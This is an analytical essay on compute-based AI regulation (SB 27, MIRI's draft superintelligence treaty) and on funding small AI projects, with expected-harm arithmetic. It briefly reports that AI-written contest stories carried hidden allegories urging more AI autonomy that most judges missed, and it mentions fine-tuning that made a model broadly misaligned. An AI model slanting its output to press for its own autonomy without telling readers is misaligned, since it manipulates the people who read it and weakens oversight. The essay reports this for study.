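SB 27 would regulate a company's whole research effort. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures that would apply from April 2027 to developers above the bill's spending and compute thresholds. These developers could use only a certain percentage of their compute for frontier research, which includes experiments and running AI agents as well as training. They would also have to wait for a period after last changing a model's parameters before using that model to automate their own research, though they could still sell access to it in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they think it could slow AI development, and they advised one of the organisations behind it.

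Limits on single training runs miss much of what large companies do, since a company with enough chips could do many smaller runs instead. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold and the old US threshold also don't count inference, so a developer can stay below them by training a model less and running it for longer. A cap on research compute would also cover experiments and AI agents.

A company rule also fits the danger from automated research better, because a model can speed up progress most where there are plenty of chips to test its ideas. A spending threshold of $1 billion largely addresses Sacks's complaint, because few start-ups spend that much on research.

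The limit still leaves out some very large projects. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $900 million would buy more compute than GPT-6 Astra's training used. A start-up would have to spend some of that money on staff and experiments, but it could train a model near the frontier without coming under SB 27. Revenue is a worse measure for this purpose, since a start-up with rich investors can train a large model before it sells anything. SB 53 partly deals with this by imposing some duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

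Regulating companies makes most sense if the danger comes from today's leading AI developers. It would do little about a small team whose method needs much less compute, or about developers who reach a dangerous ability years later at low cost.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty by four researchers at MIRI. Its first article bans superintelligence "by any means", so in principle the ban applies to projects of any size. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A bill that Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would also ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

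Inspectors can't apply such a ban directly, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before somebody has trained it. MIRI's researchers would have preferred to set limits on abilities, but they settled on compute as a substitute:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or monitoring.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must hand over their code for review, give inspectors access to their data, and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
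- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty bans training altogether.
- For models that existed before the treaty, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP.

The treaty would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. MIRI doesn't consider this very burdensome because cloud computing already works this way.

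The US and China would lead the agreement. A technical body could propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the body's director could immediately change the limits for thirty days.

The upper limit is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues expected models below this limit to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted some margin in case methods improved. They chose 10^22 FLOP as the lower limit because models of that size had seemed harmless and few hobbyists would exceed it by accident.

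The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to restrict further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each, and had published many of them. Governments couldn't stop people from using the published models, but they might stop anyone from greatly improving them. But the limit would not stop someone from giving a model a bad disposition. The fine-tuning that made DeepSeek-V3.1 broadly misaligned took at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the limit. This gap is tolerable only if none of the published models is already capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

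### How long 16 chips would take

The hardware limit is supposed to make a banned training run impractical on chips that nobody monitors. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the time that 16 H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP as 730 days. With the treaty's figure of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, the calculation is:

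16 × 9.9 × 10^14 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

According to the notes to the treaty, MIRI's two-year estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit arithmetic but doubles the chips' peak speed. It also assumes 50% utilisation, which halves the speed. These assumptions cancel out, so the estimate looks as if it mistakenly has the chips running at their full 16-bit speed for two years. At 40% utilisation, the run would take two and a half years with 8-bit arithmetic and five years with 16-bit arithmetic.

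A small hidden cluster could therefore break the treaty's approval rule long before it broke the ban on large runs. On MIRI's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for approval, in about a week. In a year they could reach 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the amount that the treaty bans. MIRI concedes that governments probably couldn't monitor clusters of this size reliably.

The eight-chip laboratory would need about five weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, so its month-long training run would be legal without approval unless it involved banned research.

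### Driving in fog

MIRI describes its proposal as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the treaty starts. It is also betting that secret research afterwards won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. MIRI doesn't claim to know that a training run above 10^24 FLOP would be dangerous. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes".

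Yudkowsky and Soares use similar reasoning for a stricter hardware limit. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on their book's companion site, they suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They admit that this would stop some people from doing interesting work. But they argue that few people would be affected, because nine H100s cost at least $270,000, and that if the limit were too high, everyone would die. They conclude that humanity shouldn't try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

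Developers have trained many models above 10^24 FLOP, including some near 10^27, and none has taken over the world. With today's methods, a limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a thousand times below an amount that has not yet led to catastrophe. The comparison with fog omits this record, which is stronger evidence that the limit is low enough, though only for methods that developers have already tried.

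On the same evidence, a project at a limit of 10^24 FLOP would need roughly three years to match today's largest models at Ho's rate, or about six years at threefold a year. Raising the limit to 10^25 FLOP would cut those times to roughly two and four years. Governments could then allow larger training runs today, but they would have less time before they needed to lower the limit or find another way to stop dangerous projects.

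MIRI chose a limit well below the frontier partly because it expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force. At Ho's rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today matches one that took about 12 times as much compute in November 2025, when MIRI published the draft. Some of the safety margin is therefore already gone, and no government has begun to negotiate.

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of limiting AI training, including the loss of useful AI, damage to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and some risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They think the current race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than limits would, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. People who accept the extinction argument may find all these drawbacks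 acceptable, but they should still weigh them when choosing between a limit of 10^24 and one of 10^25 FLOP.

### Who would bear the cost

The limit on chips would affect hardly any hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes that many chips as roughly the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A laboratory with a larger cluster could keep using it under inspection.

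The rules on training would affect academics more. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so one of 10^22 FLOP should cost about $10,000. A university group that wanted to spend slightly more would need American and Chinese inspectors to visit and approve the run. It also couldn't use the run to test a new training method, because only methods on the approved list would be allowed. MIRI wants this restriction because a new method in a monitored run would be a sign of illegal research, but testing new methods is a large part of academic machine-learning research.

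Developers of open-weight models would have to stop training general models as large as their current best. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about 5.8 × 10^24, so training any of them would have been illegal. People could keep using and adapting these models.

The treaty's technical body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP if it supervised the training. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots for particular tasks, would remain legal. A large medical model might therefore get permission while a smaller general-purpose one did not. These exceptions make the treaty less crude than a pure compute limit and help people who want AI for a particular purpose. They don't help a small group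 trying to understand or improve general AI, and any group that needs an exemption would depend on officials whom either government could overrule.

### Does this reasoning allow any lower limit?

A commenter on MIRI's post raised the possibility that 10^20 FLOP is enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that much computation in a little over a day, and no government could prevent it. The commenter concluded that people should make plans that don't require enforcing a limit that low.

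A problem with the argument for eight chips is that it could also justify lowering the limit to four, then to one, and then to a gaming PC. If the choice is between hampering some interesting projects and killing everyone, even a tiny reduction in risk seems worth a great deal. In a world of eight billion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives on average.

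Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips for mostly practical reasons. Governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They might not find one with 1,000, and clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Scher and colleagues think a limit of eight might become necessary, but they oppose monitoring ordinary people's computers even if it would work. As a precedent, they cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

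A stricter rule can also increase the risk of extinction if it makes governments less willing to sign. As an invented example, suppose a treaty would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points and has a 10% chance of adoption, for an average reduction of 4 points. If a stricter version with a lower limit would reduce the risk by 41 points but has only an 8% chance of adoption, its average reduction is about 3.3 points. Someone who cares only about survival might therefore still reject the lower limit.

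MIRI's reasoning allows a limit below which projects stay legal, but the limit depends largely on what governments can enforce and are willing to accept. Scher and colleagues also think that training on 16 H100s "probably" poses minimal risk, and the record of models that size supports them. If a much more efficient method appeared, projects below the limit could become dangerous while remaining legal and almost impossible to find. MIRI proposes to prevent this by stopping people from looking for such methods.

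### Banning research into better methods

The treaty would restrict research that greatly improves general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute needed to train it. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many sites outside inspectors' view. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, so a project could break the treaty without training a model.

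Scher and colleagues give three reasons. Steady progress would force governments to keep lowering the size of the clusters they monitor. A sudden breakthrough could force the same change without warning, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. A different kind of AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would be useless.

A rough calculation shows how much the steady kind of progress matters. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Suppose 16 H100s is the most that is safe today, and that this limit must fall as fast as the compute needed to reach a given ability.

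| Annual fall in compute needed | Limit reaches one H100 | Limit reaches a consumer PC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 5.9 years | 8–11 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5–4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.7–2.2 years |

The times would be longer if 16 H100s are well below the dangerous level, as MIRI hopes. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, governments would have to start monitoring home computers within about five years. Scher and colleagues consider the research ban less intrusive than such monitoring.

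The slowest rate in the table comes from experiments that kept training runs small. Evidence of this kind led Forethought to think that a hard cap on training runs would reduce the need for a research ban. The table supports this, since the slowest rate roughly doubles the time before home computers become a problem. But those experiments leave out gains from better data, and an average rate doesn't account for the sudden breakthroughs that MIRI fears. Forethought's point therefore weakens the first of MIRI's reasons much more than the other two.

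Limits on hardware wouldn't stop research by themselves. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations behind two leading language models needed no more than eight H100 chips, the number that Yudkowsky and Soares would leave in private hands. A ban would have to deter people from doing the research. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might share results secretly. But they estimate in If Anyone Builds It that outlawing publication would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and they leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

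The 99.9% figure is a guess. Even if it is right, the remaining 0.1% might include someone with a good idea, but that person would have no conferences, few colleagues and little money. Most progress in AI has come from people building on each other's published work, so a ban could slow the field a great deal without catching everyone. Scher and colleagues also think inspectors could keep track of the people with the skills to advance general AI, because there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them.

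The ban's boundaries are harder to defend. A more efficient way to train a medical model may also work for a general one, and better training text probably explains more of the recent gains than better algorithms do. The treaty deals with this by letting officials redraw the boundaries. Researchers would then struggle to know in advance whether a project was legal, and a small group would be less able than a large company to pay for lawyers or wait a long time for an answer.

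AI that can do research would make the ban much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running, so their proposed treaty could focus on training. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. If models like Anthropic's became widely available, a small group could use one to look for better methods on a few chips, and tracking people with the right skills would no longer be enough.

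## Should someone who accepts the argument fund a small AI project?

Most laws don't restrict small AI projects, so a funder who accepts the extinction argument has to judge each project without relying on them. A small model trained with today's methods poses almost no direct danger, so the decision depends mainly on how much the project adds to the danger from larger developers and how much good it does.

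### How small projects help large ones

A small group can help every large laboratory by publishing a better method, as university researchers did with FlashAttention, one of the low-compute innovations on Barnett's list. Once a method is public, its inventors can't choose who uses it, and the largest developers have the most to gain. A method that saves 10% of training compute frees 10^23 FLOP for a project that uses 10^24, and 10^26 FLOP for a laboratory that uses 10^27.

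Small companies also sell large laboratories training environments for reinforcement learning. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software project with a fault in it, where an AI agent attempts a task and a program grades the result. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, argue that major gains in ability now come from using more compute for reinforcement learning. Laboratories need more good tasks as they use more compute this way.

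Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2025, shows how valuable such tasks can be. It builds environments, tests and grading systems, and its eventual aim is AI that can do the work of every knowledge worker, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). By September 2025 it was reportedly working with Anthropic and offering engineers up to $500,000 a year (Dataconomy, *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, 2025). In August 2026, when Mechanize had about 35 staff, Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. Google wanted a licence to the technology and people to evaluate and develop its models, according to ifeng's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026). By mid-September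 Google had completed the deal, and Mechanize's chief executive, Tamay Besiroglu, was working at Google DeepMind (Sina, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026). Google evidently expected a lot of help from a very small company, though the price doesn't show how much faster its models will improve.

Newer sellers are even smaller. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes a start-up whose environments feed an agent live data from simulated factories, wind farms and GPU clusters. Training an open model on these environments raised the share of unseen tasks it fully solved from 25.6% to 39.5%. Better environments can also spread through published research. Lee's *EnvHarness* (2026) presents a method that finds an agent's weaknesses and automatically adjusts existing environments to target those weaknesses, which improved results by up to 9 points.

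Large laboratories sometimes hire researchers from small projects, so a funder who pays for a small team's first two years may be paying to train a large laboratory's future staff. In May 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license technology from the start-up Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

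Projects that sell nothing to the large laboratories may still buy from them. The developer of an app built on a large company's model pays that company for every token, and some of the money goes towards the next training run. Growing sales also help the company raise more money from investors.

Successful small projects can also attract investment to the whole field, because they give other investors a reason to back similar companies. Mechanize raised $9.1 million early in 2026 at a valuation of $500 million, and the Google deal months later was worth about three times that valuation. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Deeptune, which also builds environments, raised $43 million in its first large funding round before Mercor, a $10 billion company, bought it in July.

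### The quarrel over Mechanize

Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, which received money from philanthropists who worry about AI risk. When he and others left to start Mechanize in 2025, some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, called it a betrayal. One campaigner called another Mechanize founder a "sellout and traitor".

That founder replied that none of the philanthropic money had gone into the company, and that the company did not plan to make significant use of datasets or tools from his previous jobs. He had also argued publicly for years against slowing AI, so he had not abandoned an earlier position. Several people who disliked the company agreed that calling him a "traitor" was unfair.

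Critics had a better point about knowledge and trust. They suspected that the founders had used what donors had paid them to learn about AI trends to find a profitable way to speed up AI. One critic added that the affair would make donors more reluctant to fund forecasters who disagree with them, because donors could no longer trust that the work wouldn't accelerate AI.

Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that the founders had misused a grant. Even if the founder's account is completely right, the case is a warning to funders that a grant pays for skills, contacts and reputations as well as reports, and that the people who gain them can take them anywhere. Epoch AI's own research used very little compute, so a limit on training runs would not have covered it.

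### What a fiction contest might be good for

The contest that started the dispute over small contributions had more modest aims. In 2026 the company Hyperstition offered a $10,000 prize for the best AI-written fiction, with free compute for every entry. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 426* advertised the contest, and Hyperstition had received one of the blog's grants.

Hyperstition's larger purpose is safety. rhorst's *Machining Friction* describes the 5,000 AI-written novels Hyperstition had already released as training data, in which the AI character is a friendly companion and never turns evil. The hope is that models trained on such stories become slightly more likely to behave like those characters. The experiments on emergent misalignment give this idea some support, but they used concentrated fine-tuning. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, 5,000 novels of 100,000 words each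 would make up less than 0.01% of the text, so their effect on a large model might be too small to notice.

The contest entries were a modest success as literature. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, published in The Common Reader, describes them as neither slop nor especially good. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who helped organise the contest, thought the best entries were worth reading.

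Gwern also noticed that a large share of the stories were disguised allegories about AI, often about how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more autonomy. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, by the forum user networked, quotes Gwern's remark that most judges missed this while reading. The finding is useful to safety researchers because it suggests that models can give their writing a consistent slant that experienced readers don't see. It also complicates Hyperstition's plan, since stories meant to teach a model friendliness could carry a message that nobody chose.

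### One death for every $2,000?

A critic on the forum LessWrong asked why people who warn that AI could kill everyone also invest in it and promote it. The critic compared the Unslop contest to a climate campaigner's competition for the best steak cooked over coal. The coal would do little harm, but the campaigner would be advertising a fuel they want people to stop using.

Pressed for numbers, the critic assumed a 1-in-8 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, and a total investment in AI of just under $2 trillion:

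1/8 × 8 billion = 1 billion expected deaths

1 billion deaths / $2 trillion = 1 death per $2,000

By this calculation, putting $2,000 into AI development is about as bad as killing a stranger. The critic called the framework simplified. The original complaint had left out AI start-ups because their benefits are harder to judge.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the average harm per dollar. A funder needs the marginal harm, which is the number of extra deaths to expect from adding $2,000 to the $2 trillion total. The two are equal only if 1% more spending means 1% more risk. The critic's opponent was right to raise this objection. Much of the money may go on things that hardly affect the danger, such as computers to serve more chatbot users. If the largest laboratories will build a dangerous system anyway, a little extra money mostly brings the date forward.

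A better calculation includes this relationship as a separate term:

extra expected deaths = expected deaths × share of total effort × responsiveness

Responsiveness is the percentage by which risk rises when total effort rises by 1%. The critic's sum assumes that it is 1.

A lower value is easy to justify. Suppose that dangerous AI is three years away, that 1% more effort would bring it forward by four days, and that each extra year of preparation would cut the risk by a tenth. Four days is about 1% of a year, so 1% more effort raises the risk by about 0.1%, which makes responsiveness about 0.1. These inputs are invented, and a real estimate would depend on how much extra money speeds up AI and how much the lost time would have reduced the risk.

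| Money added to frontier development | Extra expected deaths if responsiveness is 1 | Extra expected deaths if responsiveness is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| $2,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $20,000 | 10 | 1 |
| $1 million | 500 | 50 |

The correction makes the harm ten times smaller, but one expected death per $20,000 is still a strong reason not to give money to a frontier laboratory for a trivial benefit. Anyone who accepts the critic's 1-in-8 risk and considers small contributions harmless must believe that responsiveness is far below 0.1. At 0.0001, for example, it would take $20 million to cause one expected death.

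People who think extinction is almost certain have more reason to believe that a small project adds little to the risk. If the risk is already 90%, more effort can raise it by at most 10 percentage points, and a small project will barely change it. So the people most worried about AI don't always have the most reason to avoid contributing to it, contrary to what the critic argued. Someone who puts the risk at 50% might have more to lose from speeding up AI than someone who puts it at 99%.

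The $2 trillion total is also debatable. The risk comes from all the money developers will spend before they build a dangerous system, including money nobody has invested yet. Including that future money would lower the average harm per dollar, while counting only the part of the total that pays for frontier development would raise it.

The critic's opponent guessed that contest entrants used a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens, which left AI companies a few hundred dollars for training after costs. If the sum was $300, the table gives between 0.015 and 0.15 expected deaths. At the lower figure, a reduction in extinction risk of one part in 60 billion would offset the harm, and the discovery of the hidden allegories could easily have achieved that. Nobody can measure harms or benefits this small, so the calculation is more useful for larger grants, or for projects whose influence is very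 large relative to their budgets.

### Other investors, feedback and setting an example

A funder's share of total effort should include only money the AI companies would not otherwise have had. The critic's opponent argued that a company with plenty of willing investors will take less from others if one more person invests. The company ends up with slightly more money, on slightly better terms, but it gains less than the new investor put in.

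The critic thought that one person's investment usually encourages the next, and that a customer who buys an AI product raises the company's profits, which attracts investors and encourages the company to expand.

Which of them is right probably depends on the company. A famous laboratory that turns investors away could easily replace one who left. An unknown start-up may find it much easier to raise money once a respected person has backed it, so a small early investment can increase its total funding by more than the amount invested. This suggests that funders should worry more about being the first to back a harmful start-up than about being one of thousands who back a giant company.

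The critic conceded that buying existing shares sends no money to the company. Selling them is mainly a signal, and it matters most from the large funds that do supply companies with capital. The opponent planned to keep buying a broad index fund, even though companies trying to build frontier models arguably make up more than a tenth of the American stock market by value. The purchases would barely affect share prices, and the savings would allow more time for safety research and calls to Congress.

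They also disagreed about whether a boycott could ever work. Another participant argued that refusing to invest in fossil fuels became practical because solar power and batteries got cheap, whereas AI has no substitute. The critic answered that campaigns against fossil fuels helped make the alternatives cheap, and that companies can still hire people or buy ordinary software instead of AI. Those substitutes are adequate for some office work, but they wouldn't help a company whose competitors are using AI to do far more.

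The critic's worry about public example doesn't depend on the amount of money. Governments find it harder to restrict a popular and profitable industry, and voters may doubt a warning about extinction from someone running an AI contest. If that person is well known, the example could matter more than a few hundred dollars in tokens.

The opponent thought this kind of reasoning could condemn almost anything. A hug can spread a disease that causes a pandemic and kills millions, but people should still hug their families. The critic replied that human contact does more good than harm overall, except during a pandemic, while someone who expects AI to cause extinction believes AI development does more harm than good.

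That answer deals with hugs, but the critic's rule still has a problem. Under the rule, if a group of actions does net harm, people should presume that each action in it is harmful, so the result depends on how someone defines the group. "AI development" can include both a tumour detector and the largest training run, and their average effect is a poor guide to either. As the opponent pointed out, a presumption based on the group is useful only to someone who knows nothing else about the action, but a funder can learn much more from the application.

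Attracting attention to AI may also do less harm than it once did. One commenter in another discussion used to oppose all work on AI, because any impressive project might convince more people that bigger models would keep getting better. After ChatGPT convinced the large companies of this, the commenter saw much less reason to avoid other AI projects, but still thought working on capabilities at the leading laboratories was probably bad.

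### Avoiding the few harmful start-ups

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks almost all start-ups are good for the world because they solve people's problems. He thinks a few do harm, usually by making "a leveraged bet" on very powerful AI or by speeding up research done by AI. He considers the music generator Suno and the image generator Midjourney good for the world, and thinks Elicit, which uses AI to help people search research papers, has probably not sped up dangerous AI much.

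Habryka believes that people who take advanced AI seriously are especially likely to found harmful AI businesses. They anticipate powerful AI and automated research before most investors do, so their knowledge is worth the most money in businesses that pursue them. People from a forecasting institute founded Mechanize, which fits this pattern.

Habryka's test is more practical than the critic's presumption because a funder can apply it by reading a business plan. It also catches indirect contributions better than a compute limit does, since a company that sells training environments may train no large models itself. The test is weaker at accounting for investor interest. Habryka concedes that AI art companies might draw enough extra money into the whole industry to be harmful on balance.

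### Investing and giving the profits away

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invests in AI companies and spends the proceeds on AI safety. He and the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn gives three reasons for his policy: well-known AI founders can easily raise money without him, he can give more away if his investments do well, and the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments should be worth most.

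Whether Tallinn's policy reduces risk depends heavily on how much money from other investors he displaces, which is disputed. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into a frontier company and later donates a $100,000 profit to safety work. If other investors would have supplied $90,000 anyway, the investment added only $10,000 to AI development. The investment and donation together would then reduce total risk if a dollar of safety work removed more than a tenth as much risk as a dollar of development added. But if the investment encouraged somebody else to put in another $100,000, it added $200,000, and a dollar of safety work would have to remove more than twice as much risk as a dollar of development added.

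It also depends on being able to sell the shares in time. Tallinn has said this seriously constrained his giving, and that his policy works badly if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

An investment can also affect the investor's judgement. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, become biased in its favour or take part in something he thought increased the risk. Tallinn agreed that signalling approval was a real drawback and said it had made him hesitate, but he still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. Another writer suggested that investors should publish their concerns about a company before they invest, so that people thinking of working there could read them. This would have little downside for Tallinn and would deal with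 part of Dai's objection.

### Paying for protective tools

Some funders and researchers would rather pay for AI that makes catastrophe less likely. Their suggestions include forecasting systems that warn governments of new dangers, tools that help rival countries negotiate and check each other's promises, software that finds and fixes security flaws, and AI that does safety research. They argue that such tools are valuable even if companies would eventually build them, because it could matter a great deal if an AI that improves safety methods arrives even a few months before one that improves capabilities.

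A small group can help build these tools without training a large model. It might collect the records of good forecasters for a model to learn from, design software around someone else's model, or persuade officials to use the tools. Supporters point out that none of this needs an international agreement, whereas delaying dangerous abilities might need one.

But the tools could also do harm. Better negotiation software might help a small group seize power, and an AI that makes good forecasts would be useful to almost anyone. Some supporters therefore prefer to concentrate on AI for safety research, since businesses will probably pay for forecasting and negotiation tools without help from philanthropists.

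Safety start-ups face a similar difficulty, because making a model more reliable can also make it more capable. In a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The survey came from a company that promotes safety start-ups and argues that any extra capabilities would be negligible next to what the rest of the industry already produces. This may be true of most projects, but an unusually good method can matter far more than the average one. The company also acknowledges that organisations founded for safety have gradually turned into ordinary AI developers.

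### How one fund handles the uncertainty

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes part of Tallinn's money, asks its evaluators a version of the marginal question. They state how much they would value each additional dollar given to each applicant. The fund combines their answers and has no fixed cutoff for which projects deserve money. Grants through the fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn gives away about the same amount by other means.

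Tallinn says the evaluators often argue about whether a project would do more good than harm. He thinks ordinary investors almost never have to ask this, because they assume that anything a new company does for other people benefits those people. Estimating the value of the next dollar, however carefully, won't help if the evaluators are wrong about whether the project is harmful.

The dispute over Mechanize showed that funders can also be unclear about what they are trying to achieve. Some critics said Epoch AI's donors had wanted to slow AI down. One commenter doubted this of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and thought it might only want to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding them up. A grant agreement that stated the purpose would have made it easier to tell whether Mechanize's founders had acted against it, though it could not have stopped them from changing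 jobs.

### A medical image classifier

Suppose a group of hospitals wants $1 million to train a model that finds tumours in scans. The model can't plan or write, and the hospitals would publish their medical results but no new training methods.

The project would contribute to frontier development mainly by renting chips, since that money supports the companies that build data centres. If 1% of the grant ended up funding extra frontier development, that $10,000 would cause between 0.5 and 5 expected deaths by the values in the table. A tool that finds cancers earlier in several large hospitals could save more lives than that, so even someone who uses the critic's figure of one death per $2,000 could support the project.

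The project would also pass Habryka's test, because it isn't a bet on powerful AI and doesn't automate AI research. A funder of protective tools might have better uses for the money, but would have no reason to think the classifier is dangerous. The answer would change if the team planned to develop and publish a better way of training neural networks in general, because the project's largest effect might then be outside medicine.

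### A training-efficiency method

A university group wants $100,000 to test an idea for training language models with less compute. All its experiments would fit on eight H100s, and it would publish the results.

Judged by its budget, the grant would cause between 5 and 50 expected deaths. But the budget is a poor measure of the group's share of total effort. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that every large laboratory adopts the method, and that it then saves them 1% of their compute. If that helps them about as much as 1% more effort would, the calculation becomes:

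1 billion × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10,000 expected deaths if responsiveness is 1, or 1,000 if it is 0.1

Someone else might have found the same method soon afterwards. If the grant gives the laboratories the method for only a tenth of the time before dangerous AI arrives, the figures fall to 1,000 and 100, which are still about twenty times the estimates based on the budget.

For someone who accepts the argument, this is a much worse grant than the classifier, even though it costs a tenth as much. Habryka wrote about start-ups, but his objection to speeding up AI research would apply here too. Tallinn's policy wouldn't justify the grant, since a university grant earns no profit to give away. Cheaper training would benefit people who use AI for medicine or education, and it would let safety researchers run more experiments, but the large laboratories would get the same saving on far larger runs. MIRI's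 draft treaty would restrict this kind of research at any size.

A funder could ask the group to study why the method works but not to publish a version others can use. This condition would be hard to enforce once students moved to other laboratories, and many academics would refuse it.

### A seller of training environments

A start-up with six employees wants $500,000 to build environments in which AI agents practise software engineering and machine-learning research. It plans to sell these environments to the largest laboratories.

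Here the contribution is the product itself, which would help to automate AI research. Both the critic and Habryka would have strong reasons to refuse funding. The start-up's small size doesn't weaken those reasons, because its customers would supply all the compute needed to turn its work into a more capable model.

Tallinn's reasoning is the best case for investing. Other investors are clearly interested in this market, so they might fund the company anyway, and the early profits could be large. But the company would earn the most if its environments did the most to improve frontier models, so an investor would have the most money for safety when the investment had also done the most harm. That link is weaker for an investor in a large AI company, which earns part of its income from products that don't make its next model better.

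The proposal would be more attractive if the environments taught something protective, such as repairing security flaws or checking another AI's work for sabotage. A funder would still need to know who was buying them, because a laboratory could use the same environments to train a general model, and an agent that learns to find security flaws can also exploit them. The start-up could promise to sell only to safety teams, but that promise might not last if the founders lost their independence, since Mechanize and Contextual AI both ended up with staff going to Google.
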